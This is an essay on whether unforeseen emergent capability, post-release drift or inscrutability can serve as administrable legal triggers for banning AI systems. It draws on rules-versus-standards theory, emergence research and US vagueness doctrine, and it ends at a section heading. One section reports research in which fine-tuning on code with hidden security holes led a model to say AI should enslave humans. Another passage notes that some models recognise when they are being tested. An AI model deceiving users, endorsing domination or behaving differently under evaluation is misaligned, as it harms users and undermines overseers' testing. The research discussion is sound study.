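# Can unpredictable emergent capability serve as a legal trigger for banning an AI system?

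## What a legal trigger must do, and the three properties proposed as triggers

Most product laws regulate a product by its purpose or by the harm it does. A medicine needs approval for a named disease, for example, and a car has to pass a crash test. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would instead prohibit a system because it has an ability that nobody designed or foresaw, because its behaviour changes after release, or because nobody can explain how it arrives at its outputs.

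The proposals respond to the way developers build modern AI. A training process adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does well on its training data. Because nobody writes out the instructions a large model follows, the developer has to run tests to find out what it can do. Those tests can miss a skill for months because nobody thinks to look for it, which is an intuitive reason to treat surprise itself as a danger sign. A legal ban, however, must be triggered by a fact, and the officials, courts and developers who check for that fact must reach the same answer.

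### Triggers, and what they switch on

*Rules and Standards* (Schlag, 1985) divides every legal directive into a "trigger", which identifies a phenomenon, and a "response", which attaches a legal consequence to it. In a speeding law, driving above the limit is the trigger and the fine is the response. In the AI proposals, the response is a prohibition, and the trigger is the fact or finding that brings it into force against a system or a person.

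A trigger can lead to responses other than a ban, and the choice of response changes how good the trigger has to be. The European Union's Digital Services Act treats an online platform as "very large" once it has 45 million users a month. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, compares this threshold with the numerical lines that some AI laws draw. A platform with 44 million users is hardly safer than one with 46 million, but such a crude threshold is tolerable because a platform that crosses it takes on extra duties and stays open. If crossing it meant closure, the law would need a much better justification for treating the two platforms differently.

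The same goes for AI. A fact that is a good enough reason to examine a system more closely may be a very poor reason to ban it. If a trigger starts a duty to report or to run more tests, a false alarm takes up some staff time, so a legislature can accept a loose test that catches too many systems. If it starts a ban, a false alarm can destroy years of work, and a miss leaves a dangerous system in use.

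### What "administrable" demands

A trigger is administrable, or usable in practice, if those bound by it can tell beforehand what it covers and different deciders reach the same result on the same facts. For a ban on an AI system, this depends on notice, evidence, timing and agreement.

Notice means that a developer can tell what the law prohibits before doing it. In the United States the Constitution also requires this, and courts strike down penal laws too vague to give fair warning. Evidence means that someone other than the developer can obtain proof, which is difficult when the company holds all the training records, test results and internal forecasts. Timing means that the finding comes while a ban can still prevent harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights for download, no order can recall the copies.

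Agreement is easy to overestimate. For example, two expert panels might apply the same legal test to the same 100 AI systems and each ban 10, with only 5 systems banned by both. The panels would agree on 90 of the 100 systems, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them banned.

| | Panel B bans | Panel B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A bans | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Panel A allows | 5 | 85 | 90 |
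| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The panels gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 systems, an agreement rate of 90%, but 85 of those 90 were systems that neither panel wanted to ban. If each panel had banned 10% of the systems at random, both would have banned the same system 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have allowed it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on 82% of the systems on average.

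Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each panel had banned 50 systems with the same 90% raw agreement, the agreement expected by chance would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.8. Raw agreement therefore overstates the reliability of any test that systems rarely meet, and a test for banning AI systems should be one that they rarely meet. Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh on rare categories, but the table shows the problem without it. Panel B would not have banned 5 of the 10 systems that Panel A banned, so the outcome for those developers depended on which panel heard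 the case.

A usable trigger must also track the danger the legislature had in mind. Two panels told to ban every system whose name begins with a vowel would agree perfectly, but their decisions would have no connection to that danger. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches cases outside the law's purpose and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it.

### Unintended emergence, drift and inscrutability

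Unintended emergence is the appearance of an ability that the developer neither aimed for nor expected. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers' questions, and a tester discovers that it also writes working attack code for a common brand of router. Researchers use "emergent ability" more narrowly, for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted. They dispute whether such abilities really appear suddenly as models get larger.

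Post-deployment drift is change in a system's behaviour or accuracy after release, caused by updates, learning or a changed environment. For example, a hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays. Two years later it replaces its scanners, and the software begins to miss cases of pneumonia on the new images, although the code has not changed.

Inscrutability means that people, including the developer, cannot explain why a system produced an output. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The developer can print every weight and repeat every multiplication and still be unable to tell the applicant why.

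Each of the three proposed properties describes a relation between a system and what some people know about it, even though it is worded like a property of the machine alone, such as weight or top speed. Whether a system has the property can therefore change while the system stays the same.

Whether an ability is "unforeseen" depends on who is predicting it and when. The company's forecasting team may have predicted the router skill in an internal memo that its safety staff never read. Once the company publishes the discovery, every later developer will expect the skill. A ban on unforeseen abilities would therefore apply to the first company but not to a rival who trains an identical model the next year, though a criminal could break into routers equally well with either model.

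Inscrutability likewise depends on who is asking and with what tools. A new method for tracing a model's internal workings could suddenly make an inscrutable system explicable. Inscrutability also depends on what counts as an explanation. A list of the five inputs that most influenced a decision may satisfy a loan officer but not seem like an explanation to an engineer.

Drift comes closest to a plain physical fact. If the X-ray software missed 4% of pneumonias in March and 9% in September, something changed. But a hospital can show that drift only if it measured the miss rate in March. The maker, pooling results from fifty hospitals, may find a steady average while one hospital's results get much worse. In the scanner case, the fit between the software and the images changed even though the software stayed the same.

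In a statute, "unpredictable" can describe either an AI system or its surroundings. The first definition of AI that the US Congress enacted, which dates from 2018 and is still in force, includes systems that perform tasks under "varying and unpredictable circumstances" without significant human oversight. The word describes the surroundings here, so a delivery robot that responded to chaotic traffic in an entirely predictable way would qualify. Cavello and colleagues found that drafters often reuse definitions wholesale from earlier laws, with little awareness of the assumptions behind the wording. A drafter who took "unpredictable" from the 2018 text for use in a ban would be applying a description of a system's surroundings to the system itself.

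Each property is hard to administer for a different reason. A ban triggered by unintended emergence almost by definition cannot give developers fair notice, because an ability they could name in advance would not be unforeseen. They therefore cannot know before training whether the ban will apply to the finished model. At most, such a law could fairly forbid them from releasing, copying or continuing to run the model after the ability is discovered. The trigger would also be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that the company did not expect the ability, and only the company would have the records. The company would have a strong incentive to write memos predicting everything, or to stop testing.

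Drift happens after release, so a ban triggered by it can halt a system but cannot prevent its release. Inscrutability can be found before release, but developers cannot yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular output. A strict test would therefore ban all large models, while a lenient one would need a threshold for how much explanation is enough.

### Fixing the content early or late

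Legal theorists have long argued over how far a legislature should settle such questions in advance. They distinguish a rule, whose content the legislature fixes beforehand, from a standard, such as "unreasonable risk", which leaves most of its content to whoever applies it. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, illustrates the difference with two fairground signs, one requiring riders to be "at least five feet tall" and the other requiring them to be "mature enough". Riders can check their height at home, but they have to wait for the attendant to decide whether they are mature enough.

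Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone must gather the information and settle the content before any case arises. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for judges assessing what they did. Since a rule is made once but a standard must be interpreted each time it is applied, a rule is more likely to be cheaper overall when the law is applied often.

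Suppose, using invented figures, that the research and hearings for a numerical rule cost $3 million more than passing a vague standard, and that each decision costs $10,000 under the rule and $70,000 under the standard. The rule saves $60,000 per decision and recovers its extra initial cost after 50 decisions, so the standard is cheaper if there are fewer than 50.

How often an AI ban would be used depends on what counts as a use. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a regulator might issue a ban once in several years, which favours a standard. But developers also use a law whenever they consult it before acting, and they would have to consult this one before every training run, every update and every new tool they connect to a model. Counted that way, the uses run into the thousands, which seems to favour a rule. Kaplow also found that people are more likely to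 comply with a law when they can easily work out what it requires. A developer who cannot tell what a ban covers can hardly comply except by luck or by avoiding anything it might cover.

The cost comparison assumes that somebody could write the rule if they spent enough. That is doubtful for unforeseen abilities, because nobody can list abilities that nobody has thought of. A legislature could get around this by specifying a procedure instead. For instance, it might require developers to file forecasts of test scores before training and forbid the release of any model that exceeds its forecast by more than a set margin. Two officials would apply this rule the same way, but it would also encourage developers to file inflated forecasts.

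Kennedy (1976) discussed this sort of evasion in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*. He credited clear rules with giving citizens certainty and restraining officials who might otherwise decide on improper grounds. But such rules are imprecise. If the reason for an age of majority is that immature people lack free will, a line at 21 will disqualify some mature people and admit some immature ones. Rules also let the "bad man" "walk the line", staying just inside the letter of the law while doing what the legislature wanted to stop. Under a standard, people who fear an unfavourable ruling stay away from the borderline.

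Kennedy set out familiar replies to this argument, which might seem to favour a vague ban for a dangerous technology. A standard deters good conduct along with bad, and a severe but uncertain penalty may deter less than a mild one that people expect to suffer. He remarked that death is likely to be an ineffective penalty for theft, and the same point applies to AI bans. A regulator that can only impose a total ban, under a test that any competent lawyer could contest, may never dare to do so, and developers will notice its reluctance.

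A trigger also affects how much discretion officials have. Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, called a directive rule-like when it binds the decider to a determinate response to "delimited triggering facts", and standard-like when the decider applies the underlying principle directly to the situation. Whether a system was trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations is a delimited fact, but whether a capability was unforeseen is not, for the reasons above. An official applying the second test will probably reason from its purpose and ask whether the surprise is the kind that ought to worry us, in which case the official's view of the danger decides the outcome.

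Legal standards can become more predictable as cases are decided under them. Coenen gives the example of an adjudicator who turns away a twelve-year-old as too immature for a ride and admits a similar thirteen-year-old, which helps the next family predict the outcome for their own child. A broad AI ban that regulators invoke once in several years will not produce enough decisions for this to happen, so developers could wait a long time for a vague statute to become clear. Higher courts can also stop lower courts from turning a standard into fixed rules. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a state court's checklist for proving that a drug-sniffing dog was reliable and required a judgement of all the circumstances.

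US administrative practice leans towards rules where they are possible. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, urged the country's securities regulator to put its policies into rules "to the maximum feasible extent". Hart (1961) considered how much rules can feasibly settle in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*. His example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. A dictionary can't settle the question, because the people who made the rule never weighed the child's pleasure against the park's quiet. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule the "open texture" of law. He traced it to two human handicaps: we don't know what facts will arise, and our aims therefore remain partly unformed until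 they do.

A ban on unforeseen abilities deliberately targets cases the legislature could not picture, whereas in Hart's park example such cases arise only at the edge of the rule. Hart argued that rules work where one recognisable feature matters so much that few accompanying circumstances would change anyone's mind. His crudest example is killing. Surprise does not matter in that way, because nobody would want to ban a model just because it unexpectedly proved able to translate Welsh. So the drafter has to add that the ability must be dangerous, which is a standard rather than a rule.

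Hart described a technique for fields where cases vary too much for uniform rules, and it suits AI better than an immediate ban. The legislature states a general aim, delegates the details to a specialised body, and withholds penalties until that body has specified what the aim requires of a given industry. This restores notice. The technique has become harder to rely on in the United States since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Cavello and colleagues warn that Congress itself must now get its definitions right. This is too strong, since Congress can still expressly delegate the power to define a term, but it has to do so in the statute's text. If a statute simply said "unforeseen" and left an agency to interpret the word, judges would ultimately decide what it meant.

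Some lawyers doubt that the line between rules and standards is clear enough to be very useful. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, would instead ask whether a test is a checklist of yes-or-no conditions or a measurement on a scale. His running example is the temporary restraining order, an emergency court order that briefly preserves the status quo. Courts were supposed to apply a yes-or-no condition, "irreparable harm", but in practice they came to weigh several factors. The same could happen to "emergent" and "inscrutable". They look like yes-or-no conditions, but abilities can be more or less expected, and outputs more or less explicable, so somebody has to choose the point on the scale at which a ban begins.

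Whether a word is factual enough to support a rule can also change over time. Kennedy's example is "competition" in antitrust law, which one expert thought could yield precise answers and another thought unusable without further rules. "Emergent ability" could be factual enough if researchers can agree on how to measure a jump in ability and can forecast it from smaller models, because a legislature could then write the measurement into law. But if the jump appears on some tests and not others, two honest laboratories could give a court opposite findings about the same model.

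## Are emergent abilities real, and can they be forecast?

Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether language models acquire abilities in jumps as they get larger. The answer bears only indirectly on a ban on unforeseen abilities, because a jump can be real and still be easy to forecast. Water, for example, freezes abruptly but at a known temperature. An ability can also improve smoothly for years and still surprise everyone if nobody was testing for it. Whether the developer intended the ability is a separate question from whether anyone could predict it. A company that trains a model on computer code wants it to write programs, but may not know which version will be the first to do it well.

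The researchers' narrower definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It compares larger models with smaller ones and combines abruptness with unpredictability. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei also stressed that the trainer never explicitly specifies these abilities, since the model only learns to predict the next word. A legislator who uses the word "emergent" may therefore be making claims about abruptness, predictability and intention together, although evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

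### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues plotted published test scores for several families of language models against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. In a typical plot, the score stays at the level of random guessing while compute grows tenfold or a hundredfold, then climbs steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until the version with 13 billion parameters (weights), which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models reached the same point only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

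Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how hard forecasting can be. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Its developers, who knew it best, plausibly suspected its architecture or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model of about the same size. But more compute turned out to be enough. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the suggested redesign, scored above chance.

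Wei and colleagues thought that the size at which an ability appears can vary, since better training data can bring it out in a smaller model. They also acknowledged that their evidence might be flawed, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make gradual progress look sudden. On six of the tasks, they used a finer measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and found that even small models were improving. They thought the scoring method was only a partial explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests.

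### How a scoring method can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed a theory from the flaw in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the correct answer is 30 tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p³⁰, while the average number of wrong tokens is 30 × (1 − p).

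| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens out of 30 | Answers that are fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

The model in the table makes steadily fewer mistakes from row to row. But its "exact match" score, which counts only perfect answers, barely changes as per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and later jumps from 21% to 74% while per-token accuracy rises by four points.

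To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For constants c > 0 and α < 0, and an answer L tokens long:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

chance of a perfect answer ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

Because L is in the exponent, longer answers make the curve look more like a jump, even though the loss does not change suddenly. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they are not, but thought the approximation was close enough to reproduce the published curves.

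Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.1% will probably get zero on a test of 100 questions and so appear to lack the ability. Large gaps between model sizes also exaggerate it. Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four GPT-3 sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. Performance that seems to jump between those two sizes might rise gradually across sizes in between that nobody tested.

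"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored. It had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, which counts only fully correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. The paper then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and most of the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

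"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model ranks the correct option first and 0 otherwise. The claims of emergence therefore came mostly from all-or-nothing scoring. These figures count scoring methods and claimed abilities, so they don't measure what share of tasks has a real jump.

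In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They worked in computer vision, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities, and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only if every character in a sequence was right.

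The study allows that language models can have emergent abilities, and describes only some of the earlier claims of such abilities as mirages. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further than the evidence when it presented the study as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

### Two legal lines that ban different models

Suppose one statute bans any model that gets at least 50% of 30-token answers fully right, and another bans any model with a per-token accuracy of at least 90%. Of the four models in the table, the first statute bans only the one with 99% per-token accuracy, and the second bans three.

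A careful drafter could fix this by converting one line into the other. The thirtieth root of 0.5 is about 0.977, so under the simple formula a per-token line at 97.7% would ban the same models as the exact-match line. But that conversion only works for 30-token answers. The matching per-token line is 87% for 5-token answers and 99.3% for 100-token answers. An agency could therefore move an unchanged model over the 50% exact-match line by choosing questions with shorter answers.

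Even this fix fails when errors cluster, as they do in real models. Suppose model A gets 97% of tokens right and makes its mistakes at random, so about 40% of its 30-token answers are perfect. Model B gets 90% of its answers perfectly right and half the tokens wrong in the other 10%, so its per-token accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. A ban at 50% exact match would apply only to model B, while a ban at 96% per-token accuracy would apply only to model A. No conversion can make the two thresholds agree, because the two metrics rank the models differently.

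Tests could still be useful as legal triggers. If a statute specified the questions, the length of the answers and the scoring method, two laboratories could reach the same result. But its drafters would have to defend those choices, and the word "emergent" would no longer affect whether the ban applied.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey that now also covers work from 2026, criticised the re-analysis on several grounds. One is that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the correct answer is 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Another is that the graph showing accuracy improving smoothly once there are more test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis. This flattens a rise from below 10% to nearly 100%, which most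 people would call a jump.

The third objection from Berti and colleagues concerns the cutoff for BIG-Bench, where the emergence score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical step from one model size to the next. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, so the gap is 85 points, the typical step is 10, and the emergence score is 8.5. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's group counted an ability as emergent only above 100. They suggested that anything from 20 upwards might qualify, but their own example is below that too. A court asked to find a "sudden" improvement would also have to choose a cutoff, with no scientifically established one to use.

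I would not take these objections as a refutation of the arithmetic in the table.

Even when a model's per-token performance improves smoothly, there can be a real and sudden change in how many of its answers are useful.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the theory more directly. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tracked their scores on 12 sets of questions as the training loss fell. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight sets, the scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

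Du and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing score on the two exam sets with continuous scores, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The threshold stayed where it was, which the 2023 theory does not predict.

A legislature still could not write "a loss below 2.2" into a statute, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so one company's 2.2 is not comparable with another's. Later work also weakened the evidence for a link between loss and ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 2 model further in Basque and other languages. One version was trained only on the new language, and the other also on some English. The two were almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up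 to seven percentage points.

Testers often put a few solved examples into the prompt, and a model can pick up the pattern from them, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) examined whether this explains emergent abilities, testing four model families on 22 tasks. Without the examples, emergent abilities disappeared on all but two tasks, one of which relied mainly on memory and the other on a feel for grammar. Berti and colleagues doubt that the finding applies to newer models, which do well on hard mathematics and science questions. The dependence on prompts still matters for a ban, because an official who tests a model without examples may miss an ability that a user with a better prompt would find.

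Work from 2025 and 2026 has changed the dispute by studying many training runs instead of a few famous models. As Berti and colleagues report, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, varying the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had failed. The chance that a run learned the task rose smoothly with size. Zhao and colleagues found similar groups when they retrained parts of two larger language models, even when they measured performance with a continuous score.

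If the same holds for the largest models, two companies could use the same training procedure and only one would get a model with the banned ability. Neither could tell beforehand which. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the result as much as redrawing every starting weight at random. Nobody has repeated a frontier training run 200 times to check whether the largest models vary in the same way, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

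Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, analysed scores for thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But the leaderboard mixes models from many developers, and if scores in each family jump at a different model size, the average can still rise gradually. Their finding is therefore compatible with Zhao's, and it is a reason not to infer a general threshold from one family of models.

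Some of the jumps reported in 2022 came from how the models were scored, and others persist under continuous scores. Havlík thinks the argument over scores and loss misses the point, because emergence is about how a complex system organises itself. Berti and colleagues tend to agree and would look for a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, but they concede that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have never been checked this way. This may be the right test for science, but it would be a poor one for a court, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous with or without such a mechanism.

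### Which score matters for harm

A smooth curve is reassuring only if it measures what people care about. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the natural measure is all-or-nothing in many settings that matter for policy. A program that breaks into a server either works or fails, and one with 29 of 30 tokens correct may not run. For a harm like that, exact match is the relevant score, and the jump in it is a jump in danger even if the choice of score produced the jump. The paper also cites Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) for the point that a smooth substitute measure can be hard to find.

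The argument is limited because attackers can often try again. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the attacker can see at once whether it worked. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. A ban triggered at 50% exact match would allow both models. Someone with a little skill could also repair a nearly correct program by hand.

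Which score a law should use therefore depends on the harm. If failed attempts take little effort and are easy to recognise, as with guessing a password, a model becomes dangerous well before its exact-match score starts to climb. If a failure has serious consequences or is hard to detect, the success rate of a single attempt matters more. A law can account for this difference only if it bans a named ability rather than "emergent capability" in general.

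### What forecasters can predict

Developers can forecast a model's loss well, because it falls along a regular curve as compute grows. They can also forecast scores on a task once models have begun to improve at it. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Forecasting is difficult when every existing model still does no better than chance on a task, because those scores don't indicate when improvement will begin.

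Snell and colleagues found a way to get some information out of the flat part. If they fine-tuned a small model, meaning that they trained it further on examples of one task, the ability appeared earlier than it otherwise would. More examples brought it forward further. They measured the shift for different amounts of data and fitted a curve:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of training examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. Extending the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

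To check the method, they fitted the curve on models with 3 billion parameters, which performed at or near chance, and predicted when models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would start to succeed. The method worked on all four tasks they tried, but only over a small range of compute. For MMLU, they could predict the turning point from models trained with 4.3 times less compute. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for common-sense questions. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so even a 4.3-fold range would have been too small to predict PaLM's success on Word in Context from a model of GPT-3's scale.

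They also made one forecast they could not check. On a hard programming test where Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero, they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. If Meta had trained a 300-billion-parameter model that passed the test, a court would struggle to say whether the ability was foreseen, because 300 billion is within the range but below the best estimate.

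The method also raises doubts about what it means for a smaller model to "lack" an ability. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that would have happened anyway or brings out an ability that was already there. If the smaller model already had the ability, then the ability does not meet Wei's definition of emergence. Whether a smaller model counts as lacking an ability depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. Two companies with identical models could reach different conclusions about what was foreseeable because one put more effort into elicitation.

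According to Berti and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice tests and found that each step from a model's raw probabilities to its final score weakened the link with scale. Part of the difficulty is that a forecaster also has to predict how the model will spread its probability over the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 30% chooses correctly if the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrongly if they get 45%, 15% and 10%.

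This somewhat weakens the reassurance from the 2023 paper, since a smooth curve for the correct answer is not enough by itself to forecast the score. Other methods did better under favourable conditions. Berti and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted loss from compute and then scores from loss, with errors of about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one. They also report that Ye and colleagues (2023) could predict BIG-Bench results very accurately from past experiments, but less well for previously unseen combinations of models and tasks. A regulator would mostly need forecasts for such unseen combinations.

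In one recent result, an abrupt change followed a predictable law. Gu and colleagues (2025; also covered by Berti and colleagues) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share, it began to learn them. The jump appeared in a continuous measure, so the scoring method did not create it. The threshold changed with model size along a regular curve, and Gu and colleagues confirmed the pattern on facts from Wikipedia. A developer who knew the curve could have forecast the jump, so the ability would count as emergent under Wei's definition (absent in smaller models but present in larger ones) and still be foreseeable.

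Li and colleagues (2025) studied warning signs during training in a model with 7 billion parameters that sends each piece of text through a selection of specialised sub-networks. The routes became more orderly as the model's abilities improved, and measures of that order tracked its test scores with correlations above 0.97. A developer could use such a signal to pause a training run, but an outside official would need access to the inside of the model to do the same. The signal also gives no notice before training starts.

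All these methods need somebody to name the task first. Wei and colleagues accepted that we probably do not know the full range of tasks that language models can perform, and better curves will not identify the missing ones. Scores can also mislead, since a released model's results may drift after an update and some recent models can recognise when they are being tested. A law could reasonably require forecasts for a list of dangerous abilities, within a short range of compute and with stated margins of error, but no existing method could support a duty to foresee every ability a model might have.

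### Behaviour that nobody intended

Forecasts of test scores concern a model's capability, or what it can do. Its propensity, or what it tends to do, can also change in ways the developer did not intend. In the best-known example, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 samples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. None of the samples concerned ethics or the treatment of people. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original model never did.

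In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the user's requests to say it was for a computer security class. The wider bad behaviour did not appear. An inspector who read only the code in the two training sets could not have told which would produce a harmful model. The difference seems to have come from what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

Wei's definition ties emergence to model size, but this behaviour came from a small amount of extra training, and the model did not need to grow. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A statute that defined emergence by comparing larger models with smaller ones would miss this behaviour, even though it fits the ordinary meaning of "unintended" better than most of the jumps on Wei's list.

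Turner and colleagues report that a survey before publication showed that experts, too, found the result highly unexpected. This is unusually good evidence for a court, because somebody recorded the predictions before the answer was known. For most abilities no such record exists, and a judge would have to work out what experts had expected by relying on their memories and a company's internal messages.

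Broad misalignment from narrow training is no longer surprising. Berti and colleagues now list it among the known harmful behaviours of language models, so a developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code today could hardly call it unforeseeable. A ban on unintended behaviour would still apply, but it would depend on proof of what the developer intended. Betley and colleagues intended to train a model that wrote insecure code, and they succeeded. To decide whether the model's broader misalignment was "unintended", a court would have to determine how far an intention extends beyond the training examples.

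The behaviour was also intermittent, which makes it hard to establish by testing. If a model gives a harmful answer to 20% of suitable questions, an official who asks ten of them will see no harmful answers about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the rate is 2%, that rises to about 82%. Two officials could easily reach different findings about the same model unless the law fixed the number of questions and the rate of harmful answers that counts as a failure.

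## When is a risk-based ban too vague? Johnson v. United States

If a penal law leaves two officials free to reach opposite findings about the same model, a developer in the United States can ask a court to declare the law void for vagueness. If the court agrees, it refuses to enforce the law and leaves the legislature to write a better one, rather than picking the best reading and applying it, as it would with a merely ambiguous statute. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Davis* (2019) that a vague law "is no law at all".

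One of the doctrine's two grounds is fair notice, and the classic case is *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma made it a crime for a state contractor to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Employers in the same town paid different wages for the same job, and nobody could say where a locality ended. The Court struck the law down because people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application".

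The other ground is arbitrary enforcement. California required people who loitered on the street to show the police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Officers detained or arrested Edward Lawson, who liked long walks, about fifteen times in two years. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court held the law void because each officer could decide what counted as reliable, and it called this ground the more important of the two. It had already written in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that a vague law hands "basic policy matters" to police, judges and juries. But it upheld the ordinance in that case, which banned noise that disturbs a school in session, because a jury could check whether lessons were going on and whether the noise disrupted them.

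These grounds resemble the notice and agreement that an administrable trigger requires, but the constitutional minimum is much lower. Courts routinely uphold laws against "unreasonable" conduct, although two juries may well disagree about what is unreasonable. A ban may therefore survive a vagueness challenge and still have a poor trigger.

### The clause that failed

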